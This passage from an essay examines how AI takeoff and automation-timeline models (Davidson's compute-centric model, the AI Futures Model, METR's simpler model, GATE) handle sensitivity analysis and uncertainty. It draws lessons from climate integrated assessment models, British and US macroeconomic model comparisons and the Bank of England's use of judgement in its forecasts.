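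Butler and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying parametric controls and dependencies in integrated assessment models*, calculated variance-based indices for DICE with a climate policy fixed in advance, instead of letting the model choose the best policy for each set of inputs. They measured how far costs could deviate from the plan, and found that the ranking of inputs changed with the policy, the decade and the kind of cost. They also found that one-at-a-time tests on inputs chosen by experts gave inaccurate results for some of the main sensitivities. A claim about "the most important input" is therefore incomplete unless the modeller also states the output and what she held fixed.

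### Davidson's takeoff model

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. The central input is how much more effective compute the second requires than the first. Davidson's best guess was four orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times as much, but he found anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible and described the evidence as weak.

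With every input at its best guess, takeoff lasts about five years. Sampling the inputs together gives a median of about three years, with the middle 80% of runs ranging from 0.8 to 12.5 years. Two features of the sampling make the median shorter than the best-guess result.

- Some combinations are impossible. If AGI needs only a thousand times more effective compute than the largest existing training run, the gap can't be 10,000. Ruling out such combinations lowered the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3, and shortened takeoff by about a year.
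- AI research may be easier to automate than other work. Allowing for this possibility took off about another year.

The direction of an effect can depend on what the modeller holds fixed. Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* explains that if the compute needed for AGI stays the same, a narrower gap makes takeoff faster but AGI later, because the weaker systems that come first do less to speed up research. When Davidson also let the compute requirement vary, faster takeoff instead went with earlier AGI, as both occurred in the runs where AGI was easy to build. Varying only the gap would therefore suggest that a government facing a fast takeoff has more time to prepare, whereas the full simulation suggests that it probably has less.

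Davidson stresses the influence of the difficulty of building AGI most, since this input affects both the size of the gap and the speed at which developers cross it. Epoch AI, which coded the model, put a separate ranking of its parameters online, but *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, also by Epoch AI, calls this ranking "superficial" and directs readers to the Monte Carlo results instead. Davidson's figures for takeoff speed leave out the slowest futures, because they cover only the runs that reached full automation by 2100. The project's results page, *Monte Carlo analysis*, puts the probability of reaching it by then at 89%.

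### The AI Futures Model and a simpler alternative

The AI Futures Model describes its own sensitivity analysis as basic. The main sliders on its website control the most influential parameters. The parameter with the largest effect is the rate at which doublings of the time horizon get easier, which can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

Kokotajlo discussed one-at-a-time tests in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). With his parameters, the automated coder arrived in 2029. Switching to steady doubling moved it to 2034, and then shortening the doubling time to about four months brought it back to 2030. But he doubted that he should have left the other parameters alone. Somebody who believes in steady doubling probably has a different idea of what a time horizon means, and so might also require a different horizon for full automation. Changing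 one input at a time may therefore combine assumptions that are inconsistent with each other.

The group also sorted its Monte Carlo runs by outcome and found a link that single tests would miss. In this model, a fast takeoff is more likely when a superhuman coder arrives early. In 17% of all runs, progress after full automation accelerated at least as sharply as in the old AI 2027 model, counting only improvements in research taste. Among runs in which a superhuman coder arrived in 2027, the figure was about 35%. Part of the link comes from the modellers' assumption that AI which improves quickly at coding also tends to improve quickly at research taste. Kokotajlo wasn't sure that the link was right. He reasoned that if AGI comes late, developers will have accumulated so much compute that takeoff could be extremely fast.

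METR's smaller model is easier to examine. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a test that moved each input across its range while drawing the others at random, and tracked the median year in which AI can do 99% of AI research. This is much better than holding the others at a single best guess. Two inputs dominated:

- how quickly software gets harder to improve
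- how much more effective compute it takes to automate further tasks.

METR measures the second of these with a number called 1/v, defined so that effective compute must grow by a factor of e^(1/v) to raise automation from 50% to 73%. METR's range for 1/v was 1.5 to 4.2, which implies a wide range in the compute needed to automate the last few tasks.

| 1/v | Growth in effective compute to go from 50% to 73% | Growth to go from 50% to 99% |
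|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.5-fold | About 1,000-fold |
| 3.6 | 37-fold | About 15 million-fold |
| 4.2 | 67-fold | About 240 million-fold |

The median date didn't reach 2036 until 1/v exceeded 3.6. A high value for the difficulty of improving software gave a median of 2034. METR concluded that both inputs would have to be high to put the date after 2036. The relative importance of labour and compute in research made little difference because both were growing so fast.

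METR held some assumptions fixed in every run. Compute grew 2.6-fold a year and human research labour doubled each year until 2029, after which growth in both slowed along a set path. The analysis therefore can't show how much the date depends on investors continuing to pay for chips, although METR does say that progress could stall if growth in compute and labour slowed around 2030. All the runs also shared some deliberately cautious assumptions, such as that AI never fully automates the work, which can't be changed without changing the equations.

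### What the ranges are worth

Pindyck objected to Monte Carlo simulation in climate economics because modellers who don't know an input's value don't know its distribution either and have to invent one. Drawing thousands of random values from that distribution makes a guess look like a statistical finding.

Davidson's newer takeoff model shows how this can happen. In this model, software progress speeds up by itself if a key parameter, r, is above 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. It uses log-uniform distributions, which make equal ratios equally likely, so the two ends of the range determine both the median (the square root of 0.4 times 3.6) and the 58% chance that r is above 1. If the modellers had set the lower end at 0.2, without any new evidence about AI, that chance would have been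 44%, and acceleration would have been less likely than not.

Other groups' ranges are no better supported. METR describes its own as "basically educated guesses" based on other models and on asking around. It also thought the model probably couldn't be tested on earlier years, because AI automated so little research before 2025. The AI Futures group was later able to compare its distribution with the speed-up at Anthropic, which had looked very unlikely under that distribution.

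A sensitivity analysis's ranking of inputs can be useful even if the probabilities are not. Butler and colleagues, for instance, wanted to know which inputs could upset a policy, and explicitly did not claim to know how likely any combination of inputs was. But a ranking also depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, as a rough version of Davidson's calculation shows. The length of takeoff in years is the gap in effective compute, in orders of magnitude, divided by the speed at which developers cross it, in orders of magnitude a year. The table uses Davidson's range of 1 to 8 for the gap, then a narrower range with invented limits. The speed ranges from 0.25 to 1, also invented, and all values within each range are equally likely.

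| Range for the gap | Variance due to gap alone | Variance due to speed alone | Variance due to interaction | Chance that takeoff lasts under 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 50% | 42% | 8% | 21% |
| 2 to 6 | 31% | 64% | 5% | 17% |

Narrowing one range reverses the ranking but hardly changes the probability. Somebody deciding what to study next would choose the gap before the change and the speed after it. Rankings are therefore not automatically safer than probabilities. They are informative when they stay the same across several sets of ranges that people who disagree would each accept. The bottom of a ranking is probably the most dependable part. If an input has a wide range and its total index is still close to zero, people can stop arguing about it unless the equations change.

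Pindyck is right that these simulations can't create knowledge about r or the damage function, but they can show which missing knowledge would matter most. Modelers can present that result honestly only if they show readers where the ranges came from.

### What to report about a takeoff model

A takeoff modeller should report the range of every input and where it came from: a measurement, a survey (even if she only asked three colleagues), another model or her own judgement. Saltelli and colleagues recommend checking whether modellers have inflated or deflated their ranges. Saltelli (2016) suggests involving outsiders earlier, by discussing with them which inputs may matter and asking a wider group of reviewers to help set the distributions. For the AI Futures Model, this could mean running the simulation twice, once with the group's ranges and once with ranges from a critic such as titotal.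 Inputs that rank highly in both runs would deserve the most attention.

She should also list the inputs that stayed fixed, such as the path of compute in METR's runs, and any links she imposed between inputs. If she left out runs that failed to reach full automation, she should report how many.

A modeller can show interactions between inputs by publishing each input's first-order and total indices side by side. A large difference between the two means that changing that input alone will mislead readers. She needs separate indices for the date of full automation and the speed of takeoff, since different inputs may drive them. Newer methods can extract the indices from the 10,000 runs of an ordinary Monte Carlo simulation, which addresses the usual objection that they take too much computation. By Anderson and colleagues' formula, a brute-force calculation for 51 inputs with samples of 10,000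 would take 26 million runs. Groups that already publish Monte Carlo simulations could therefore add the indices without running their models again. The standard indices assume that the inputs are independent, so a modeller who has linked some of them would need a measure like the one Anderson and colleagues used for DICE.

The most useful figures for a government are the input values at which the policy conclusion would change. Suppose officials need four years to pass a law and staff an inspectorate, and want to finish before automation reaches 100%. In the rough calculation above, they can wait until 20% automation to start only if the gap is larger than four times the speed.

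| Speed, in orders of magnitude a year | Smallest gap that leaves four years |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 |

This table contains no probabilities, so Pindyck's objection to invented distributions doesn't apply, but its results are only as reliable as the equation behind them. The table also needs two columns, one for each speed. A modeller who kept the speed at 0.5 would report that waiting is safe for any gap above 2. That would mislead officials if AI research sped up and the true speed were 1, because Davidson's best guess of 4 for the gap would then leave them exactly four years, with no margin for delay.

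## Comparing models built on different structures

The table of four-year margins depends on dividing the gap by the speed, which assumes that the speed stays constant. If the speed actually doubles once developers have crossed half the gap, then with a gap of 4 orders of magnitude and a starting speed of 1 order of magnitude a year, takeoff lasts three years instead of four, and officials who needed four run out of time. An analyst could draw 10,000 combinations of gap and speed without noticing the error, because every run would use a constant speed.

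Modellers sometimes discover such a problem when no setting gives a believable result. By default, GATE predicts economic growth of 23% in 2027, which Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* calls extremely unlikely. Epoch AI tried making the tasks that AI can't do a much tighter bottleneck, but this usually didn't prevent the surge, so it wrote optional extra equations, including the one for uncertain investors. It could recognise the problem because people know roughly how fast economies grow. Nobody has a similar benchmark for the later stages of a takeoff, so the main alternative is to compare models with different equations.

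### Eight hundred versions of one relationship

Economists have decades of data on temperature and output, but theory doesn't determine which equation should link the two. In *The GDP-Temperature relationship*, Newell, Prest and Sexton (2021) estimated a model for every combination of the following choices.

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the temperature effect | None, a straight line, a quadratic, a cubic or a flexible curve | 5 |
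| Shape of the rainfall effect | The same five | 5 |
| What the weather affects | The growth or the level of output, with or without effects from the previous three years | 4 |
| Controls for other influences | Two ways to remove shocks that countries share, times four kinds of long-run trend for each country | 8 |

Multiplying the options gives 800 specifications. The economists used data from 166 countries between 1960 and 2010. In their main test, they estimated each specification on about 20 years of data, used it to predict growth over the next five years, and repeated this for other periods.

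Many specifications predicted about equally well. Among those without country trends, leaving out temperature changed the typical error by less than 1%. The historical data are therefore little help to economists in choosing the curve. Warming could still be harmful, since a country's growth in any one year depends mostly on other things.

Newell and his co-authors then discarded the specifications that predicted significantly worse than the rest. The table shows what the remaining specifications implied for world output in 2100 if the planet warms by 4.3°C.

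| Surviving specifications | 95% range for the change in output |
|---|---|
| Temperature affects growth | −84% to +359% |
| Temperature affects the level of output | −8.5% to +1.8% |

Among growth specifications with a curved temperature effect, the choice of equation added about as much uncertainty as the parameter estimates within each equation. An economist who varied only the parameters of one specification would have missed the uncertainty from the choice of equation. Whether a model included country trends, a choice unrelated to temperature, could also decide the result. Two well-known studies had used similar data, one with these trends and one without. Removing the trends from the first, or adding them to the second, reversed the sign of the projected effect of warming.

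Economists can partly test whether heat affects growth or only the level of output by looking at the year after a hot one. Suppose growth is normally 2% and a single hot year lowers output by 0.5%.

| Year | Growth if heat affects the level | Growth if heat affects growth |
|---|---|---|
| Hot | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Next, with normal weather | 2.5% | 2% |
| After that | 2% | 2% |

Newell and colleagues found rebounds about as large as the initial fall, which suggests that heat affects the level of output rather than its growth rate. Dell, Jones and Olken, whose study Pindyck had cited, also found a reversal but still interpreted their estimates as effects on growth. The rebound is good evidence about passing heat waves, but a country that stays hot may not recover in the same way.

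All 800 specifications used each country's own temperature, so they omitted an important alternative, the global average temperature. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2024) used this measure, which is more closely related to extreme weather. It estimated that 1°C of warming lowers world output by more than 20% in the long run, about ten times as much as earlier work suggested.

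### Averages and scenario databases

The US government avoided choosing one model structure for its official social cost of carbon by averaging the results of DICE, FUND and PAGE. DICE and PAGE gave about four times FUND's damage in 2100, so if FUND's figure is 1, a simple average of the three is 3, which is not close to any model's estimate. Replacing FUND with a second copy of DICE would raise the average to 4 without any new evidence about the climate.

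Teams that model energy and emissions publish their results side by side more often. The Energy Modeling Forum has organised comparisons since 1976. Teams run the same scenario with matching assumptions, and in some projects they use the same population and carbon price purely to see how differently their models respond.

The IPCC used to write its own emissions scenarios. Critics objected to how those scenarios converted currencies, among other things, and the panel decided to assess scenarios produced by outside researchers instead. In 2007 modelling groups formed the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC) to lead the scenario work. Skea, Shukla and colleagues report in *Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* that a dozen teams submitted more than 400 scenarios to a shared database for the 2018 report on 1.5°C. The scenarios came from work accepted for publication, but publication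 is a fairly weak check on a model's inputs because papers don't list them all.

### What the climate panel changed

Critics of the IPCC's fifth assessment, completed in 2014, complained that readers couldn't see inside the models. The panel held a meeting in 2017 to discuss how to "open the black box", and made several changes for its sixth assessment:

- It added an annex on scenarios and modelling methods.
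- It chose some authors who had published criticism of the models for the chapter on long-term pathways.
- It asked teams for more of their inputs, such as the cost of building and running each technology.
- It undertook to keep the data and scripts behind the main figures public for up to ten years.

The modellers made changes too. By February 2021, the IAMC had a wiki with full descriptions of 15 models and short reference cards for the others, and some teams had released their code.

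Jim Skea and Priyadarshi Shukla co-chaired the IPCC group responsible for these reforms, so they write as insiders. But they suggested ways to judge whether the reforms had worked. One test, more demanding than counting documents, was whether policymakers understood the main modelling choices, which might show in the questions they asked researchers.

Robertson (2021) argued in *Transparency, trust, and integrated assessment models* that the database for the 1.5°C report couldn't ensure reproducibility because it lacked critical input data and supporting documents. He wrote that the IPCC would have broken its own commitment if the sixth assessment had the same gap. Asking for technology costs met only part of his objection, because a reader with a scenario's results and some of its inputs can compare it with other scenarios but may still be unable to run it.

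Butnar, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A deep dive into the modelling assumptions for biomass with carbon capture*, measured how much an outsider could find out about models' assumptions for one controversial technology. It involves growing plants for energy, then capturing and burying the carbon dioxide. Most pathways that limit warming to 1.5°C or 2°C rely on it, and it would have to grow from about 1 million tons of carbon dioxide a year to several billion by 2050. The researchers examined six leading models, including their own, using only public documents. They gave each assumption 1 point if the modellers explained it clearly, half a point if they explained it partly, and none if they didn't specify it.

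| Assumptions about | Share of possible points, across the six models |
|---|---|
| The wider system, such as discount rates and carbon prices | Over 80% |
| The supply of plant material | Over 60% |
| Costs | 60% to 80% |
| Energy and capture technology | 10% to 60% |
| Transport and storage of carbon dioxide | Under 40% |

No model did best in every category, so each team could copy something from another. However, a score of zero could mean either that the modellers had hidden an assumption or that the model didn't include that factor at all.

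### Why agreement can mislead

A database with 400 scenarios from a dozen teams contains far fewer than 400 independent pieces of evidence. Suppose one team submits 120 scenarios that all rely heavily on carbon removal, and 30% of the scenarios from each of the other 11 teams do too. Then 51% of all scenarios rely heavily on it, and an author could truthfully write that "most scenarios" do. If each team counted equally, the figure would be 36%.

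Giving each team's model equal weight doesn't correct for an assumption the teams share. Butnar and colleagues found that all six models treated energy from plants as carbon neutral, although a harvested forest can take anywhere from no time to centuries to reabsorb the carbon. Most of the models also seemed to base the cost of transporting and storing carbon dioxide on a single 2004 report, with later updates that were hard to trace.

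If n models are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation, ρ, between its errors, averaging them is only as good as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent models.

| Models averaged | Independent models they are worth if ρ = 0 | If ρ = 0.2 | If ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 12 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 400 | 400 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.5, even a million models would be no more informative than two with independent errors. Nobody knows the real correlation, because the outcomes needed to measure those errors are decades away.

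IAMC's *Towards an open model intercomparison platform for Integrated Assessment Models scenarios* (2025) reports that most scenarios in the IPCC database come from comparison projects that are not open to every team in the world. It proposes a platform where anyone with an integrated assessment model could help design the experiments, submit results and evaluate them, which might bring in more varied teams. It also acknowledges that money and staff would be short and that the quality of submissions would vary.

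### Running rival economic models on the same inputs

In 1983, Britain set up a permanent bureau to compare economic models. The University of Warwick's *More about the ESRC Macroeconomic Modelling Bureau* explains that teams funded by the bureau's sponsors had to deposit their current models and data with it. The bureau's contract also covered the Treasury's model, while the Bank of England deposited its own only occasionally and by choice.

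Fisher, Tanna and colleagues (1989), in *Comparative Properties of Models of the UK Economy*, ran six standard policy simulations on five of the deposited models. They traced the differences in the results to the models' treatment of exchange rates, imports, consumption and price changes, which gave economists specific equations to argue about. A later article with the same title, which its publisher put online in 2020, describes experiments with common rules for income tax and interest rates. Without such rules, a tax cut might look more effective in one model only because its central bank didn't raise interest rates in response.

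*New Methods for Macro-Financial Model Comparison and Policy Analysis* (Wieland, Afanasyeva and colleagues, 2016) describes a disagreement over the American stimulus of 2009. Two of President Obama's advisers averaged two models, holding interest rates constant throughout, and estimated that a lasting rise in government purchases worth 1% of GDP would raise GDP by 1.6%. Critics using other models, in which interest rates could soon respond, put the effect of the stimulus at about a sixth of the official estimate. Policymakers couldn't easily tell how much of the gap came from the equations and how much from the assumption about interest rates.

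In 2012 researchers from six institutions published a comparison of nine models. They gave every model the same spending plan and tried three assumptions about interest rates.

| Interest rates | Effect on GDP |
|---|---|
| Respond as usual | Well below the extra spending in every model |
| Stay constant for one year | Larger, but still below the extra spending in every model |
| Stay constant for two years | Slightly above the extra spending in some models and far above it in one |

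The assumption about interest rates evidently explained part of the dispute. The researchers also suggested that the outlier's result came partly from its structure, in which prices adjusted much more freely than in the other models. Wieland, who had co-written the critics' study, thought the comparison supported that study's lower estimate. The comparison came three years too late to inform Congress's vote on the stimulus.

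Comparisons used to be slow because every team had to run its own model. In one project, reported in 1991, the teams needed more than a year of meetings to agree on the inputs. The Macroeconomic Model Data Base, run from Goethe University Frankfurt, lets one person make the comparison. For each model, the software can replace the original interest-rate rule with a common one and add a few equations that define comparable variables, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. According to the database's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a common spending shock always equals 1% of GDP, whatever its size in the original model. IMFS's *Macroeconomic Model Data Base (MMB)* now lists more than 160 models, with files for replicating each one.

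Comparing models can help officials even if it doesn't show which one is right. Wieland and colleagues describe a test of interest-rate rules in 11 models of the euro area. Rules optimized for one model often did much worse in others, while a simple rule based on current inflation and growth did fairly well in all 11.

Publishing code does not guarantee comparable results. Correa-Jimenez, Davies and Siddique (2024), in *Macroeconomic modelling*, found that even experts struggled to explain why British forecasts differed, because the institutions used different data, models and time horizons. They suggested that every institution also produce a "UK standard" forecast, perhaps once a year, using the same data and time horizons of two and five years.

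### Designing an AI comparison

AI modellers would first have to agree on what they are predicting. Their current milestones differ.

| Model | Milestone |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model | A company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| METR's simpler model | AI can do 99% of AI research |
| Davidson's 2023 model | AI could automate all cognitive tasks |
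| GATE | AI can do every task in the economy |

The first definition, from the AI Futures Project, is met once the AI is more valuable than the engineers, even if the engineers are still useful. A modeller who treated it as 100% automation would probably give too late a date.

Small differences in a threshold can also matter. In METR's model, going from 90% to 99% automation multiplies the effective compute needed by 11^(1/v), which is between 36 and about 24,000 over METR's range for 1/v. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, two people who agreed on everything except whether "automated" meant 90% or 99% would publish dates 1.6 to 4.4 years apart. To avoid this, each team could report the dates at which its model reaches several fixed levels of automation, such as 50%, 90% and 99% of AI research tasks.

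The teams would also need a shared baseline, with the same starting date, data cut-off, number of researchers and path for compute. METR's model takes the path for compute as an input, but in GATE the planner chooses it. The economists' method suggests replacing the planner's investment decisions with the common path and leaving the other equations unchanged. This would probably require access to GATE's code, not just its website.

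Finally, every team would apply the same test shocks. Even "halve the growth of compute" needs a precise definition. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year, halving the percentage increase gives 1.8-fold growth, while halving growth on a logarithmic scale gives 1.6-fold. After five years, compute would be 19 times its starting level under the first definition and 11 times under the second, compared with 119 times in the baseline.

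Two hypothetical models show why the shocks are worth running. In both, full automation needs 4 more orders of magnitude of effective compute, and hardware and software each add 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. In model A, software improves at that pace regardless of hardware. In model B, researchers need more chips for their experiments, so the pace of software progress is proportional to the growth of compute.

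| Test | Years to full automation, model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5 | 5 |
| Compute growth halves, on a logarithmic scale | 6.7 | 10 |
| Compute stops growing | 10 | Never |

A government that saw only the baseline would think the models agreed, even though they would have very different implications for a limit on computing power. Another useful test would hold AI's help with research at its current level, which would show how much of each forecast depends on the feedback loop.

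Each team should run the tests with its own preferred inputs as well as the common ones. If two models give 2029 and 2036 with their own inputs but 2031 and 2033 with shared ones, different inputs account for about five years of the seven-year gap and different equations account for the other two. Running the preferred inputs also guards against a problem Kokotajlo raised, which is that a shared value may make no sense in a model that defines the quantity differently.

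The AI Futures Project did something similar with its own models in December 2025, when it worked out why its new model gave later dates than its old one. The comparison was useful, but it couldn't reveal assumptions the modellers had never questioned, because largely the same people built both models. Researchers who use AI to predict the weather and climate have gone further. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) sets out a common experiment, a format for results and limits on how teams may train their systems. Its design shows that a young field can agree on such rules, although the models involved do not forecast AI.

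Someone outside the AI Futures Project could start with its published code and add other models as their builders released them. To include models whose code is private, funders could require grant recipients to deposit their models, as the Warwick bureau's sponsors did. Funders would also have to keep paying for the comparisons. The bureau's sponsors reduced their support over four contracts and ended it in 1999.

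## Judgement between the model run and the published forecast

Central bankers and AI forecasters both adjust their models' results using their own judgement, so the official code can produce a number that nobody at the institution believes. Even if every team deposited its code, comparing the models' results would therefore not always show what the forecasters predict.

### How the Bank of England makes a forecast

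The fullest public account of the process is *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024). The Bank's directors asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting after the Bank largely failed to foresee the inflation that began in 2021. He drew on about 60 interviews and three weeks at the Bank. The Bank produces its forecast in four steps.

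1. Five or six weeks before an interest-rate decision, staff take their previous forecast and update it for new data.
2. They estimate the current quarter and the next one separately, mostly from early data and short-term methods. The longer forecast has to match those two quarters.
3. They present a provisional forecast to the Monetary Policy Committee, the nine people who set interest rates. Members question it and add their own judgements.
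4. After more meetings and revisions, the committee approves the forecast in the week before its decision.

In recent years, for example, members came to believe that inflation was pushing up wages more strongly, and for longer, than the models implied, so they changed the forecasts for inflation and wages. Staff record such judgements and usually carry them into the next round, where the committee may add more. The invented figures below show how the judgements build up.

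| Inflation forecast for two years ahead | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Judgement carried over | 0 | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| New judgement | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Published forecast | 2.3% | 2.5% | 2.8% |

The published forecast never moves by more than 0.3 points between rounds, so no single change looks large. By the third round, though, judgement accounts for a quarter of the published figure, and someone who ran the code would get 2.1% instead.

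An outsider would have learned even less than this from the Bank's code. COMPASS, which the Bank was slow to document publicly, was still officially its main model in 2024, but staff no longer used it to estimate what a change in interest rates would do. The model assumed that people always expect inflation of 2% in the long run, and its simulated economy tended to return to normal too quickly. Staff relied on other models and on judgement, and used COMPASS mostly to add the pieces together and keep the national accounts consistent.

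The forecast also rests on assumptions that the committee doesn't choose. It takes the future path of interest rates from financial markets, and government policy from official announcements. In February 2021 the Bank forecast high unemployment because the government had not yet announced an extension to its furlough scheme, which paid the wages of idle workers. Almost everyone expected the extension, and it came shortly afterwards. In November 2022 the Bank forecast a long recession, largely because markets expected higher interest rates than the committee probably did. *What is forecasting for?*, published in the trade publication Central Banking, said that possibly no one believes in the resulting projection.

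Other central banks separate staff and committee views more. European Central Bank staff publish a forecast that the policymakers do not formally approve. The Bank of Canada's staff give a complete forecast to the governing council, which publishes its own version and keeps the staff's private. The Federal Reserve publishes anonymous projections from individual policymakers but withholds its staff forecast for five years, so outsiders can compare the two only long after the decision.

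### Whether judgement helps

The economist Christopher Sims studied the same question two decades earlier in *The Role of Models and Probabilities in the Monetary Policy Process* (2002), for which he interviewed staff and a few policymakers at the Swedish, European, British and American central banks. At all four, subjective forecasts by specialists in particular parts of the economy played an important role. Sims also compared 17 years of forecasts from the Fed's model with the Fed's longer record of subjective forecasts. His analysis became one of the standard references for the high quality of the Fed staff's forecasts.

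The Fed's early forecasting record supports the use of judgement, but its advantage later shrank. Earlier research found that between 1970 and 1991 the Fed forecast inflation and output better than commercial forecasters. D'Agostino and Whelan found that from 1992 to 2001 it kept this advantage only for inflation, and only over very short horizons. Both the Fed and the commercial forecasters also lost much of their lead over naive methods. By 2010 Fed economists had a DSGE model, the same type as COMPASS, whose forecasts were competitive with the official ones and often better.

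A short-lived advantage is roughly what one would expect if judgement mainly adds recent information. Staff talk to businesses and read the news, so they may know about a strike or a cold winter before it shows up in the statistics. This helps them forecast next quarter's inflation. It probably helps much less with inflation three years ahead, and there is no obvious reason it should help them forecast the date of full automation.

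### What Bernanke recommended

Bernanke accepted that forecasters need judgement, but he worried that repeated small adjustments can hide a fault in the model. If staff have to raise the wage forecast by hand every quarter, the wage equation may be wrong, and correcting the output each time removes the pressure to fix the equation. He also found that software was outdated, models were poorly maintained, and staff moved results between models by hand. Each forecast took so much work that staff had little time to investigate why earlier ones had failed.

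He made 12 recommendations:

1. Finish modernising the software that handles data.
2. Give staff enough time to maintain, test and re-estimate the models.
3. Replace COMPASS or overhaul it thoroughly.
4. Cover banks, housing, energy and supply in the new framework, and allow people's long-run inflation expectations to drift.
5. Regularly investigate forecast errors, including the judgements behind them.
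6. Reward staff who build up expertise in one subject.
7. Give the committee alternative scenarios alongside the central forecast.
8. Publish some of those scenarios.
9. Put less emphasis on the central forecast, and warn readers when the committee doesn't share its assumptions.
10. Shorten the economic discussion in the policy statement.
11. Stop publishing fan charts.
12. Repair the software and models first, and change communication more cautiously.

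Bernanke's eleventh recommendation, on fan charts, caused the most argument, although journalists rarely printed the charts. A fan chart shows the most likely path of a variable such as inflation, surrounded by bands that widen with time. The outermost band should contain the outcome 90% of the time. Staff set the width from the Bank's past errors, and the committee could then tilt the fan upwards or downwards if it thought the risks were lopsided. Bernanke found little data or analysis behind these changes and thought they gave a false sense of precision. Committee members also adjusted the fans for inflation, growth and unemployment without systematically working out how changing one should affect the others.

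He preferred scenarios, which are forecasts with one or two assumptions changed. The Bank could show what would happen if energy prices rose by 20%, if it kept interest rates higher, or if wages responded more strongly to inflation than it believed. A fan chart shows that inflation may be higher than expected, but a scenario can also show why that might happen and what the committee would do about it.

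Aikman and Barwell's *The Bernanke Review* collects 28 responses from economists who follow the Bank of England. Most of the disagreement was about what would replace the fan charts. Charles Goodhart pointed out that the number of possible scenarios is huge, so choosing among them is even more ad hoc than drawing a fan chart. Michael Grady called it a backward step to stop putting numbers on the balance of risks. Ben Nabarro worried that a range of scenarios would let committee members avoid the main strategic questions.

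David Aikman could see no clear way to hold the committee to account for its scenarios, and this objection matters most for AI. Fan charts can be checked against outcomes, because over 40 forecasts about four outcomes should fall outside a 90% band, and if 15 do, the bands are too narrow. But a forecast of what happens if energy prices rise by 20% can't be tested if they rise by only 5%. Bernanke wanted the Bank to replace its fan charts with a record of its past errors, which would show how wrong it had been but not how uncertain it was about its current forecast. A forecaster can publish scenarios and probabilities together.

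Several contributors thought Bernanke should have gone further and proposed giving the staff a forecast of their own. Jack Meaning argued that the existing forecast worked badly both as advice to the committee and as a message to the public. Others wanted the committee to publish the interest rates it expected, an option Bernanke had discussed but left for later. One economist, whom Aikman and Barwell quote without naming, doubted that presentation mattered much, arguing that the committee had misjudged the economy and would have made the same decisions with either fan charts or scenarios.

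The Bank has since acted on much of the advice about errors and scenarios. In January 2026 it published its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), which it presented as part of its answer to the fifth recommendation. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) sets out the technical method. The spreadsheet accompanying the February *Monetary Policy Report* (Bank of England, 2026) contains figures for the scenarios as well as the central projection. Peel Hunt's *Bank of England scenarios from the April Monetary Policy Report* (2026) describes how the committee used scenarios again in April when it weighed the effects of a war in Iran.

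In its annual report, the Bank of England (2026) claimed good progress on its response to Bernanke but planned further changes for the year ahead. Andrew Sentance, a former committee member, complained in February that the response had put more pressure on the Bank's staff and resources (Commons, *Bernanke Report Added Burden On BOE*). Bernanke had expected the changes to need extra resources at first, so he put the software before the scenarios.

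### The AI Futures Model and its authors

AI forecasters have a simpler process, with no committee or weekly meetings, but they also adjust their models' results. When the AI Futures Project released its new model in December 2025, it published the model's results and, separately, what two of the authors believed. The table gives Eli Lifland's figures.

| | Model with Lifland's parameters | Lifland's own forecast |
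|---|---|---|
| Median date for full automation of coding | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Date by which he thought it 90% likely | 2062 | 2085 |
| Chance of superintelligence within one year of it | 26% | 30% |
| Chance of superintelligence within three years of it | 43% | 60% |

Lifland moved the first date later mainly because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes and because it didn't account for a possible shortage of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the AI 2027 model's result, forecasting a superhuman coder in 2030 when the model gave December 2028, and by the end of 2025 he thought his own date looked better than the model's. He made a smaller adjustment this time because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly.

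For the period after coding is automated, Lifland adjusted the model's forecast towards faster progress. The model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. He thought these effects could bring superintelligence within three years even where better research alone would not, which is the main reason for the increase from 43% to 60%. A government that read only the model's output would expect automation sooner than Lifland does, but would also expect more time to react once it came.

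Daniel Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened the range on both sides. He gave a 9% chance that things would go "crazy" by the end of 2026, and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. He intuitively felt that full coding automation couldn't be more than five years away, but the model's results conflicted with this, and he mostly deferred to them. He leaned towards later dates out of caution, but he also had private information that pointed to earlier ones.

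Kokotajlo at least told readers that he had private information, though they couldn't check it. He planned to revise his forecast within about three months, once more was known, and expected the revision to bring his dates forward. This is slightly odd, because a forecast should already include everything the forecaster knows. If he expected on balance to move his dates earlier, he should have done so already, unless his reasons for caution offset that expectation. The group's forecasts did move earlier in its first update of 2026, although it attributed the change to public information.

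Kokotajlo and Lifland disclosed more about their adjustments than the Bank of England usually does. They published their numbers before and after adjustment, with reasons, and Lifland included a supplement listing every adjustment he had considered. Kokotajlo acknowledged that he had "just eyeballed" his distribution for the speed of takeoff.

### A mode read as a median

The group had more trouble with the single date in the title of *AI 2027*. Many readers took 2027 to be the authors' median, the date with a 50% chance on either side. By publication, it was Kokotajlo's mode, the year he thought most likely.

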